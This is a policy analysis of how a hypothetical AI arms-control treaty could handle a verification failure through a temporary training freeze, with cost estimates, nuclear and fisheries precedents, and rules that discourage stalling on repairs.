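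On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Later that month an American official knew of no informal understanding between the two governments, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* (2026). Russia's pledge was therefore unilateral.

Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that by November a Russian-led military alliance was expressing regret that the initiative "was not implemented". Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised dialogue on nuclear risks at their Shenzhen summit on 19 November but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

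Lavrov's condition requires Russia to judge from a distance whether the United States is keeping to the limits. New START protected that kind of observation by forbidding each country to interfere with the other's national technical means, but the ban expired with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) mentions a political commitment not to interfere as one possible replacement. An AI agreement could put a similar ban in the standstill clause and keep it in force even if the parties suspended the rest of the agreement. The ban would forbid A to hide cooling equipment from satellites or jam B's sensors during the repair.

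## What a freeze costs the parties that comply

When a party obeys a freeze, its chips sit idle, its products and research arrive late, it may fall behind rivals, and states outside the agreement continue their AI work. Only the idle chips have a market price. States A and B are still hypothetical, but the prices below come from named sources.

### Idle equipment

Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at $500,000, or $31,250 per chip. An owner who writes that off evenly over four years loses about $21 a day per chip, whether or not the chip does any work. If every chip is off, A loses about $43 million a day and B about $21 million. If 30 per cent are idle, A loses about $13 million a day and B about $6.4 million.

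Newer prices are lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. By then most buyers had switched to chips that do more work per dollar, and based on Epoch's data, the average purchase in late 2025 cost about $11,300 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, and notes that experts disagree about how long chips last. Spreading the cost over six years instead of four would cut the daily figures by a third.

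Rent is closer than a write-off to what the chips could have earned, because a write-off measures what the owner paid. The H100 rental index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is $2.82 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a similar figure for transactions in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

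| Cost measure | A, all chips idle | A, 30% idle | B, all chips idle | B, 30% idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31,250 per chip over four years | $43 million a day | $13 million | $21 million | $6.4 million |
| $26,000 per chip over four years | $36 million | $11 million | $18 million | $5.3 million |
| $11,300 per chip over four years | $15 million | $4.6 million | $7.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Rent at $2.74 an hour | $132 million | $39 million | $66 million | $20 million |

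The last row overstates the loss, because rent also covers running costs that fall when the chips are off. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a full shutdown would save A about $4.7 million a day in electricity. Newer chips also earn less rent per unit of work. SemiAnalysis lists the B200, which is more than twice as fast as an H100, at $3.68 an hour.

At the highest purchase price, a 60-day freeze that idles 30 per cent of A's chips costs A about $770 million. If the freeze lowers the chance of a forbidden run by B by one percentage point, it is worth that cost to A only when such a run would do more than about $77 billion of harm. At market rent, the harm would have to exceed about $240 billion.

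### Delayed products and research

How much a party loses by complying with a freeze depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 110 days.

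A 30-day halt to all progress would therefore mean losing 30/110, or about 0.27, of a doubling. A model that would have reached a 24-hour time horizon would reach about 20 hours instead. The estimate does not depend much on how METR treats its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

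This is an upper bound because work on algorithms and on products that use existing models would continue while large training runs were paused. If the runs then resumed where they had stopped, later models would arrive up to 30 days late, plus any time needed to restart.

As AI progress speeds up, a party that complies with a freeze loses more progress each day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR assessed Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research. A freeze that also restricts a laboratory's internal use of its models would therefore delay research more than a freeze on training alone, but it would also prevent more of the progress that worries supporters of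 a freeze.

Delay can also hurt users. If a hospital is waiting for a better diagnostic model, the wait may harm patients, and chip prices don't reflect that harm. Letting operators serve existing models avoids the worst disruption but doesn't help people who need a model that does not exist yet.

### Why equal rules fall unequally

A rule can treat both states equally in several ways. It can idle the same share of each state's chips, idle the same number, or leave the same number running. Using the $31,250 price, the costs are:

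| Rule | Chips A idles | A's daily cost | Chips B idles | B's daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state idles 30 per cent | 600,000 | $13 million | 300,000 | $6.4 million |
| Each state idles 300,000 chips | 300,000 | $6.4 million | 300,000 | $6.4 million |
| Each state runs 700,000 chips | 1,300,000 | $28 million | 300,000 | $6.4 million |

B's cost is the same whether the parties idle equal numbers of chips, idle equal shares of their chips, or keep equal numbers running, while A's cost varies more than fourfold. A would presumably propose idling equal numbers. B has a security reason to prefer keeping equal numbers running, because A could divert the chips still in use to a forbidden run. Idling equal shares is the obvious compromise, but it leaves A with twice as many working chips as B.

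The leader and the follower also lose different opportunities. If both stop large training runs, A keeps its lead in model size but can't extend it. Meanwhile, B can catch up on A's methods by studying its published models and research, because copying a method usually takes less computation than discovering it.

A freeze on installation tends to favour the leader. If state A has 2 million H100-equivalents, state B has 1 million, and each normally adds 100,000 a month, A's advantage would shrink from 2 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1 after two months without a freeze, because the same addition is a larger share of B's fleet. A freeze holds the ratio at 2 to 1 until the parties install the chips they held back.

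Timing can matter more than either effect. Suppose a laboratory in B finished training its next model the week before the freeze, and its competitor in A was a week from finishing when the freeze began. If the clause allows new releases, B's laboratory can release its model, while A's has only a checkpoint. If the freeze had started two weeks earlier, neither would have had a new model to sell. A clause could reduce the role of luck by postponing the release of any model that finished training shortly before the freeze. That would spread the losses more evenly but increase the total.

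### Anthropic's argument against stopping alone

A freeze does the most competitive harm to a developer that stops while its rivals continue. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and gave this as its main reason. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public benefit. The result could be a less safe world. Anthropic added that this scenario had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

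GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a collective action problem in which each developer falls behind if it slows down while others do not. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The argument holds only if the developer that stops is more careful than those that overtake it, and loses enough ground to matter. How much it loses depends on the length of the pause and the size of its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 30-day pause would use up about a sixth of that lead. The gaps between leading American companies may be much smaller, so one of them could lose its market position in a pause of the same length.

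Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios noted that a pause at only one of them could put their releases on different timelines. But pausing can also help a company. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that without the pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left.

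A weakness of Anthropic's argument is that any developer can use it. If each one believes it is more careful than its rivals, none of them stops. Anthropic responds by making some commitments conditional. It promises to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. In June 2026, it also called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios.

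The argument therefore supports a freeze that binds everyone, provided that each party can tell whether the others have stopped. This is harder when part of the verification system has failed. If A obeys the freeze while B secretly keeps training, A is in the same position as a developer that pauses alone, but does not know it. Good evidence from the verification layers that still work reduces this risk for both states, which is another reason to prefer a freeze that inspectors can check easily.

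### States outside the agreement

A and B also have to consider countries that never accepted the training limit. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them. If A and B's 3 million chips were part of that total, about 13 million would be outside the agreement, though many of their owners would neither want to train a frontier model nor know how.

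Suppose State C, which is outside the treaty, puts 200,000 H100-equivalents into one run. It can reach 10^27 FLOP in 58 days with or without a freeze, because the limit does not bind it. Under a freeze, however, A and B must stand still in the meantime and cannot train a better model in response.

A short freeze would probably use up little of A and B's lead if they are well ahead. Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the United States and China alone to hold until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". A sixty-day freeze would take about a twelfth of a two-year lead. A series of freezes, or a year-long one, would use up much more.

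Companies could also move their work abroad. A laboratory in A whose chips are idle could rent some in C and continue a saved training run there. To prevent this, the clause would have to forbid companies in A and B from training anywhere, not just on chips in their territory. Scher and colleagues would go further and deny AI chips to states outside the agreement, offer members access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, and use sanctions where that was not enough. These measures take effect slowly, so they would have to be in place before a freeze to make much difference during one.

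### The jump after a pause

A common objection to pausing AI is that it merely stores up progress. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep collecting ideas, so when the pause ends, developers can immediately train much larger models. Society then faces a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of smaller steps, and has less time to notice problems and adapt.

A short standstill can lead to a limited jump in computing capacity when it ends. If A normally installs 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, a 60-day freeze on installation leaves 200,000 in crates. After the freeze, A's fleet can grow by 10 per cent as fast as technicians can install the chips, which takes A back to roughly where it would have been anyway. A cannot recover the operations that idle chips would have performed. If 600,000 of its chips are off for 60 days, A loses about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for three runs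 at the limit.

Postponed purchases are an exception, because they can leave a state with more computing power than it would otherwise have. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. On average, a buyer who waits 60 days therefore gets about 7 per cent more performance for the same money. For 200,000 postponed chips, that is an extra 14,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 per cent of A's fleet. But the gains are uneven, because they come when a new generation of chips arrives. In Epoch's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. A freeze that delayed purchases until such a launch would produce a larger gain.

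Unlike a moratorium with no treaty behind it, a standstill ends with the agreement's ordinary limit still in force, so neither A nor B could lawfully use its stored chips for a run above 10^27 FLOP. But they could start many permitted runs on the same day, using any methods their researchers had developed during the standstill. Several stronger models might then appear within weeks of each other. A lower limit when work resumes, or permission to restart only a few runs at a time, would spread them out.

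The objection gets stronger as a freeze gets longer. After a year, A could have 1.2 million chips waiting, which would increase its fleet by 60 per cent. An owner who could not use new chips for a year would probably buy fewer, and Scher and colleagues' draft could also cap production, but neither effect is certain. Scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them would remove the stockpile. Scher and colleagues note that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. They decided against scrapping to keep safe uses of existing models and make the agreement politically easier to accept. There is even less reason to destroy equipment during a standstill for repairs, which is meant to let work resume.

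### Fuel oil for North Korea

In two cases relevant to AI, governments compensated a state for freezing its nuclear programme. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its 5-megawatt reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and stopped building two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.

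The 500,000 tonnes of oil a year more than replaced the power North Korea had switched off. Burned in a power station at 35 per cent efficiency, that much oil can supply about 220 megawatts continuously, which is close to what all three reactors could have produced. Only the smallest was running, so the oil compensated North Korea for growth it had planned as well as for output it had lost. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to decide whether to compensate a state for chips it had ordered but not yet installed.

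The United States spent more than $400 million on the consortium that delivered the oil, mostly for fuel. Shipments were often late because money was short, but the freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme at different facilities. The consortium suspended the oil in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium never completed the light-water reactors.

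The payments helped keep one site frozen for a long time, but they also tied that freeze to every other dispute between the two governments. A and B could limit this risk by stating that a party may withhold compensation only for a breach of the freeze itself. That rule would be hard to enforce against a government that had discovered a secret training site.

### Released funds for Iran

Iran and six world powers agreed the Joint Plan of Action in November 2013. For six months from 20 January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and installed no more centrifuges. It also diluted or converted its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent. In return, it received some relief from trade restrictions and access, in instalments, to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue that sanctions had trapped in foreign banks.

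Iran received the money in eight payments. Six payments of $550 million each had fixed dates, with the last due on the final day of the six months. The other two, of $450 million each, depended on Iran's progress in diluting its uranium. If Iran had broken the terms, the other side could have withheld the next payment without having to recover the earlier ones. The parties extended the arrangement while they negotiated, releasing about $700 million a month. The IAEA confirmed in its reports that Iran was carrying out its main commitments, and the plan lasted until the full nuclear deal took effect in January 2016.

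The initial payments to Iran averaged about $23 million a day, slightly more than the write-off on B's chips in a full shutdown. They cost the paying governments little directly, because the money already belonged to Iran. A and B have no comparable frozen funds, but each could place a deposit with a neutral bank when it joined. During a freeze, the bank would return part of the deposit every two weeks if the technical body confirmed that the state's chips were off. This would give both states a reason to comply but would not compensate them, because each would only get its own money back.

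In both nuclear cases, one side froze its programme and the other paid. The payments only partly explain why the freezes held, because the freezing countries also faced sanctions or the threat of force. A and B, by contrast, would freeze together, so compensation would mainly have to make up for any difference in their losses.

### Cost pools, other work for idle chips, and insurance

A pool collects money from the parties and pays those who lose most. If A and B contribute in proportion to their chips and both idle 30 per cent of them, each gets back what it put in and the pool achieves nothing. The pool becomes useful when a flaw affects only one side. If a flaw forced B to switch off 300,000 chips for 60 days while A kept running, B would lose about $385 million. If A contributed twice as much as B to the pool, A would cover about $257 million of that loss and B would bear $128 million.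 B would then have less reason to hide the flaw.

The parties could raise the money in advance through a levy. A 60-day freeze of 30 per cent of both fleets costs about $1.16 billion at the $31,250 chip price. If the parties expect one freeze every ten years, they need to collect about $39 per chip per year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the purchase price. They could instead collect the money after a freeze, as the American nuclear industry does after an accident. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, the operators of all the others must contribute, which gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other reactors. The parties would also have to decide whether a chip manufacturer should repay the pool when its mistake caused the freeze.

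Before anyone has to pay compensation, operators can reduce the loss by moving idle training chips to serving existing models, or by using them in small, separate groups for scientific simulations. There was demand for such capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, and the contract prices it lists rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour in November 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. If A moved 400,000 of its 800,000 training chips to serving users at $2.74 an hour, it would earn about $26 million a day before running costs, though the extra supply would probably lower the price.

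But chips are harder to check once they return to service. If 5 per cent of A's serving chips are unaccounted for, raising the number of serving chips from 1,200,000 to 1,600,000 cuts the time A needs to finish a run saved at 8 × 10^26 FLOP from 39 days to 29. The remaining layers could then no longer cover a 30-day freeze, so A would have to account better for the chips it returned to service or return fewer of them.

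Insurance suits a single data centre better than a whole country. Ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage to the insured property, which a legal order to stop does not cause. An insurer could sell a policy that paid a fixed sum for each day of a freeze, once the technical body had confirmed the freeze had begun. If a 60-day freeze with a loss of $770 million has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any year, A's operators would together pay at least $77 million a year for full cover.

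Companies would probably pay much more to insure against a freeze caused by a flaw in a chip that both states use. Insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming in the same month, but such a flaw would produce claims from every site in both states at once. Private insurance is therefore more practical for local failures, such as broken meters at one site. If a flaw halts work in both countries, the governments would have to back the insurers or leave the companies to bear the loss.

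## Why a party might delay the repair, and rules that discourage it

Most parties lose something each day a freeze lasts, so they have a reason to restore verification quickly. But a party may gain more from the freeze than it loses, or may prefer that nobody can see what it is doing. Figures for states A and B, and clauses without a named source, are again illustrations.

### Who gains from a slow repair

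A freeze on large training runs gives B, the follower, more reason to delay the repair, because B gains time to catch up on A's methods. A freeze on installing chips gives A more reason to delay, because it preserves A's lead in computing power.

If work continues during the repair, delay helps whichever state has something to hide, whether that is a run above the limit or a lawful military or commercial project.

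A state can delay the repair without sabotaging anything, by ordering parts late, assigning too few engineers or disputing test results. It can also slow the other side's repair. If the faulty chips come from a company in A, for example, that company could delay giving B the details it needs for a fix.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a state could finish the repair whenever it chose. If it weighed only daily gains and losses, it would delay for as long as

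*g* > *k* + *p*(*t*)

where *g* is its daily gain from the freeze, *k* is its daily cost, and *p*(*t*) is a penalty that grows with the number of days *t*.

Suppose B gains $30 million a day by delaying the repair, and the penalty rises from zero by $1 million a day. In a full shutdown, B's idle chips cost it $21.4 million a day, so delay stops being profitable after 8.6 days. If B idles only 30 per cent of its chips, the cost falls to $6.4 million a day and delay is profitable for 23.6 days. B's total profit up to the day delay stops being profitable is (*g* − *k*)²/2 in millions of dollars, where *g* is its daily gain and *k* is the daily cost of its idle chips, both in millions.

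| Type of freeze | B's daily gain | B's daily cost | Delay stops paying after | Total reward for stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | $30 million | $21.4 million | 9 days | $37 million |
| 30% idle, gain unchanged | $30 million | $6.4 million | 24 days | $278 million |
| 30% idle, gain also falls to 30% | $9 million | $6.4 million | 3 days | $3 million |

A milder freeze can therefore lengthen the delay, because it makes waiting cheaper. As the last row shows, though, B has less reason to stall if the milder freeze reduces its gain by more than the $15 million a day that B saves.

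Whether B's gain from waiting, *g*, falls depends on which activities the parties allow to continue. If both states keep serving users but stop all large training runs, B saves money while A's research stays blocked, and *g* hardly changes. If both may continue some training, A loses less ground and B gains less from waiting.

This is a weak argument for a full shutdown, which would cost A about $30 million a day more and cut off its users. A steeper penalty would be cheaper. If the penalty rose by $3 million a day, B would stop delaying under the milder freeze after about 8 days.

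*g* is the hardest number to estimate because most of B's gain is strategic, and even B's government would struggle to put a dollar value on it. If the true figure were $60 million a day, B would profit from delay for 39 days under a full shutdown and 54 days under the milder freeze.

The model also spreads the gain evenly over time, but a secret training run is worth little until it finishes. Suppose work continues during the repair and A diverts a tenth of its chips to a forbidden run. The penalties would total about $67 million over the 11.6 days A needs to finish a run saved at 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or $1.7 billion over the 58 days it needs from zero. A government that expected a decisive advantage would pay either sum. Fines can discourage stalling for commercial gain, but stopping a secret run depends on the verification layers that still work.

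### What bargaining theory adds

A repair can also stall because the two states want different repairs. A might want to patch the software, while B wants new hardware and more inspectors. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models such disputes as a war of attrition, in which each side bears the cost of having no agreement and hopes that the other will give in first. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected delay is

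(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

The benefit of cooperation is 1 per year, and *x* and *y* are the shares the first state would receive under its own preferred deal and under its rival's. The states' yearly costs of holding out are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. Here too, disputes are shorter when these costs are higher. If the deals differ by 0.2, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and each state's cost is 0.1, then the expected delay is two years. Raising each cost to 1 cuts the delay to under nine months.

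Patience also lengthens the delay. If the discount rate falls to 5 per cent, the delay grows from two years to four, because a state that cares more about the future gains more by holding out for better terms. Fearon finds that a long time horizon can make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes one easier to enforce. Scholars had tended to assume that a long horizon helps states cooperate.

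Disputes over repairs would be shorter if less depended on them. If B's extra inspectors would stay for the life of the treaty, both states have good reason to hold out. The clause could provide that temporary arrangements end with the repair and set no precedent, which reduces *x* − *y*. The formula is only a rough guide, because it allows two deals and real negotiators can usually find one in between.

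*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) is about states that fight to keep a temporary advantage. Its opening example is the Tamil Tigers, who lost Sri Lanka's civil war but governed their own territory for more than two decades during it. In the paper's model, war can occur when one state holds more during the fighting than it expects to hold afterwards, the two states differ in patience, and the war is neither very short nor endless.

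B's position in a freeze is similar to a state's position in a war if B expects A to pull ahead again once training resumes. A bargain could let B keep its advantage for an agreed time and then give it up, but this fails in Spaniel and colleagues' model because the impatient state would rather fight to keep its share when the time comes. By the same logic, A has little reason to trust B's promise to finish the repair next month unless missing the date automatically triggers a penalty for B.

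Inspection games model a different choice, whether to cheat when an inspector may or may not notice. In Gan's version, monitoring deters a secret advance if

*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*

where *m* is the rate at which monitoring would detect the advance, *w* is the time available to respond, and *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example *ξ* is 0.383 and the response time is 12 months at the start of a pause, so monitors need a rate of only 0.032 findings a month. That gives a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. After a year of growth in computing power, the response time is down to 8.6 months and the required rate is 0.044.

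Suppose, in the same example, that the working system would produce 0.05 findings a month and a fault halves that rate. A fault that began at the start of the pause could last almost nine months before cheating became worthwhile, but one that began a year later could last less than two. Parties should therefore allow less time for repairs as an agreement ages, unless they improve the monitoring.

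### When a repair would expose secrets

A state may also resist a repair because it fears what outsiders would learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. In their model, the two states could always reach an agreement if monitoring exposed no secrets beyond whether a state was complying.

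Attestation is useful because it reveals so little. When it fails, inspectors have to examine more, such as cabling, job records and perhaps the models themselves. Even a state that has kept every promise might refuse this access, because it could be more than the state can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Almost all the obstructed visits involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as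 evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, inspectors could have reassured the United States and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war.

A party may also want to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Similarly, B might not want A to discover that many of B's chips are broken or that B's software uses them badly.

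Better equipment can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the 1980s, Soviet and American negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, because inspectors in a missile factory might also learn about permitted weapons. The Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. The Soviet leadership also concluded that its military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting real secrets. The 1987 treaty included inspections, though not the unrestricted ones the United States had first proposed.

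A and B could use the same idea to test a repair. The operator would erase all models and data from a randomly chosen chip, and an inspector would run a known job on it. The test device would show only whether the chip signed an accurate record.

### Emissions rules for missing data

Large American power stations have instruments in their chimneys that measure pollution hourly. Under federal trading programmes, owners need allowances to cover the sulphur dioxide they emit, so a higher reading costs them money. If an instrument fails, the owner must enter a substitute figure. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the government's online text as of August 2026, makes that figure less favourable for the owner as the instrument's record gets worse.

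| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Sulphur dioxide level the owner must enter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher |
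| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest level in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest level the plant could potentially emit |

eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* explains how owners calculate the share in the first column. For an established plant it covers the last 8,760 operating hours, which is a year of continuous running, and the owner updates it every hour during a gap. A plant with a perfect record would fall below 95 per cent after about 18 days without data, below 90 per cent after 37 days and below 80 per cent after 73 days. Hours covered by a certified backup instrument count as valid, which rewards owners who keep one.

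An owner can also use a lower figure by showing that the plant's pollution controls were working during the gap. Below 80 per cent, for example, the owner may enter either 1.25 times the highest recent level with the controls on or the highest level expected with them on, whichever is greater.

In the delay model, these steps are a penalty *p*(*t*) that rises with time, and the government does not have to prove that anyone stalled. The rules are weakest for short gaps. A plant with a good record could emit heavily for 20 hours while its instrument was off and still report the average of two ordinary hours for that period.

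An AI agreement could similarly count every unmonitored chip as fully used for training, as in the baseline for a run already in progress. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day to its run's counted total. If the last trusted total was 5 × 10^26, the counted total would reach the limit after 58 days, and the operator would have to stop the run. If it was 8 × 10^26, that would happen after 23 days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of top speed, 60 per cent of the operations counted during that time would never have taken place, so an honest operator would have a strong reason to restore monitoring.

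Assuming that chips ran at full capacity during a monitoring gap works only if inspectors can still count the chips. Assuming a lower figure based on recent use would be risky, because a state planning to disable its monitors could train lightly for a month beforehand and then at full speed. The parties might use the recent average for gaps of a few hours at sites with good records and assume full use for anything longer. As under the emissions rules, an operator could be assigned a lower figure if it showed that inspectors' seals still separated its chips into small groups.

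Pollution differs from AI training mainly in that it adds up gradually, so a payment for each extra tonne makes sense. A single run above the training limit could do most of the harm the agreement is meant to prevent, so the total assumed while verification is down has to lead to a compulsory stop as well as a charge. Even then, it would not restrain a state that had already decided to ignore the limit.

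### Fishing boats with broken trackers

When a boat's monitoring equipment fails, fisheries regulators let it keep operating for a fixed time under a cruder form of monitoring. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and similar species, requires boats on the high seas to carry a unit that reports their position by satellite. WCPFC's *Standards, Specifications and Procedures (SSP) for the Fishing Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026), which its secretariat circulated in August, sets out the procedure for when a unit fails.

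If two scheduled positions in a row fail to arrive and the secretariat cannot restore the signal, the boat's government must order the captain to report the boat's position, the time and what the boat is doing manually every six hours. If automatic reporting has not resumed after 30 days, the government must order the boat to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port. The boat may resume fishing on the high seas only after the secretariat has confirmed that its tracking unit works.

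In exceptional circumstances, such as a satellite fault, the government can allow 15 more days. The captain must then report every four hours, and the government must explain what went wrong and what it has done about it. All members can see which boats are reporting by hand and how long each has been doing so.

Governments appear to have accepted the rule. WCPFC's *CMM 2011-02 9a VMS SSPs 5.4*, a record of an earlier version of the rule, lists an average compliance score of 100 per cent for reviews in 2013 and 2024. But the commission classes compliance here as an "implementation" duty, so the score probably reflects whether governments had put the rule in place rather than whether captains reported truthfully.

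American boats also face a penalty for late or inaccurate manual reports. The captain may have to return to port and stay there until the unit works, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Manual Position Reporting Requirements for U.S. Vessel Operators in the Pacific Islands*.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a manual report is a visit by inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods that are not yet available. After two missed attestation reports, an operator could declare its workloads every six hours and admit inspectors to check the declarations against the power and network meters. If attestation was still not working after 30 days, the operator would power the chips off until the technical body had tested the repair.

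Thirty days is safe only for runs far enough below the limit. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations, so a run with a trusted total below 7.4 × 10^26 would stay under the limit even if every declaration were false. A run with a higher trusted total should stop at once.

The Pacific rules make a similar exception when the stakes are higher. For part of the year, the commission bans fishing around floating objects that attract tuna. *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (Koehler, 2022) reports that during these closures, boats using purse seines (large nets that encircle a school of fish) may not rely on manual reports, and the system checks their position every 30 minutes.

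ISSF, a coalition of seafood companies, scientists and environmental groups, criticises the commission's rules for not banning boats from transferring fish at sea while their trackers are broken. A boat could hand over an illegal catch before inspectors saw it. Similarly, a data centre operator could copy a partly trained model to another site, so an AI clause should forbid operators to move checkpoints out of an unmonitored site.

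A fixed period also encourages a stalling party to wait until the deadline. If B idled 30 per cent of its chips and faced no penalty until day 30, it would have reason to take all 30 days, compared with 24 under the rising penalty. The parties could combine the two methods, with a penalty that rises during the 30 days and a shutdown at the end.

### Spares, outside engineers and milestones

Both sets of rules pressure the operator but rely on it to make the repair. An AI agreement could also require preparations that leave the operator fewer excuses for delay.

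Keeping spare equipment is the simplest safeguard against delay. A site with 100,000 idle chips loses about $2.1 million a day, at the write-off rate of about $21 a day per chip. If a spare set of meters and cameras cost $10 million, it would pay for itself by preventing a five-day shutdown. Inspectors could examine the spares in advance and keep them under seal near the site. The spares should come from a different supplier so that they don't share a flaw with the originals.

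Nobody can keep two million spare chips, so if a flaw is in the hardware and no software update can fix it, the parties may have to tolerate it until the chips wear out. The Pacific tuna rules address a similar problem. When the commission withdraws approval from a type of tracker, boats can keep their existing units until they next replace them, for up to three years. A and B could accept a similar transition only if inspectors and meters provided enough assurance in the meantime.

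**Outside repair teams** help when a state lacks skilled engineers or its rival doubts that it is trying to make the repair. But Iraq's experience shows why a government might refuse them. A team with access to a data centre's security system could pass information to a rival or plant a new weakness. As a compromise, the state's own engineers could make the repair and outsiders could test it. Alternatively, a neutral team could report only whether the equipment passed, although Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both states trust the team.

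**Milestones** divide the repair into steps that outsiders can check. A software fault might have the following schedule.

| Days after discovery | What the state must do | How others can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report the fault and save the logs and a faulty device | Inspectors seal the device |
| 7 | Explain the cause | Independent engineers reproduce the fault |
| 14 | Submit a repair plan with dates | The technical body reviews it and confirms the orders for parts |
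| 30 | Repair one site | A random sample of chips passes a test |
| 60 | Repair the remaining sites | The same test at each site |

The penalty could start when a state misses a step, so a state that stalled would face a charge within days instead of at the end of the repair. The other state should not receive the money, because it would then profit from the delay and have a reason to withhold parts or information. The technical body could spend the money on better monitoring.

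The date the charge starts also affects whether states report faults. If the charge ran from the day of the report, a state could avoid it by not reporting the fault. The clause could instead run the charge from the last day with trustworthy data and reduce it for a state that reported within 24 hours of finding the fault.

### Telling delay from honest difficulty

A missed milestone is weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B is stalling, and that a stalling state would miss a given milestone 80 per cent of the time and an honest one 30 per cent. After one missed milestone, the chance that B is stalling is only 40 per cent. After two it is 64 per cent, provided the misses are independent. If a single late shipment caused both, the second miss adds little evidence.

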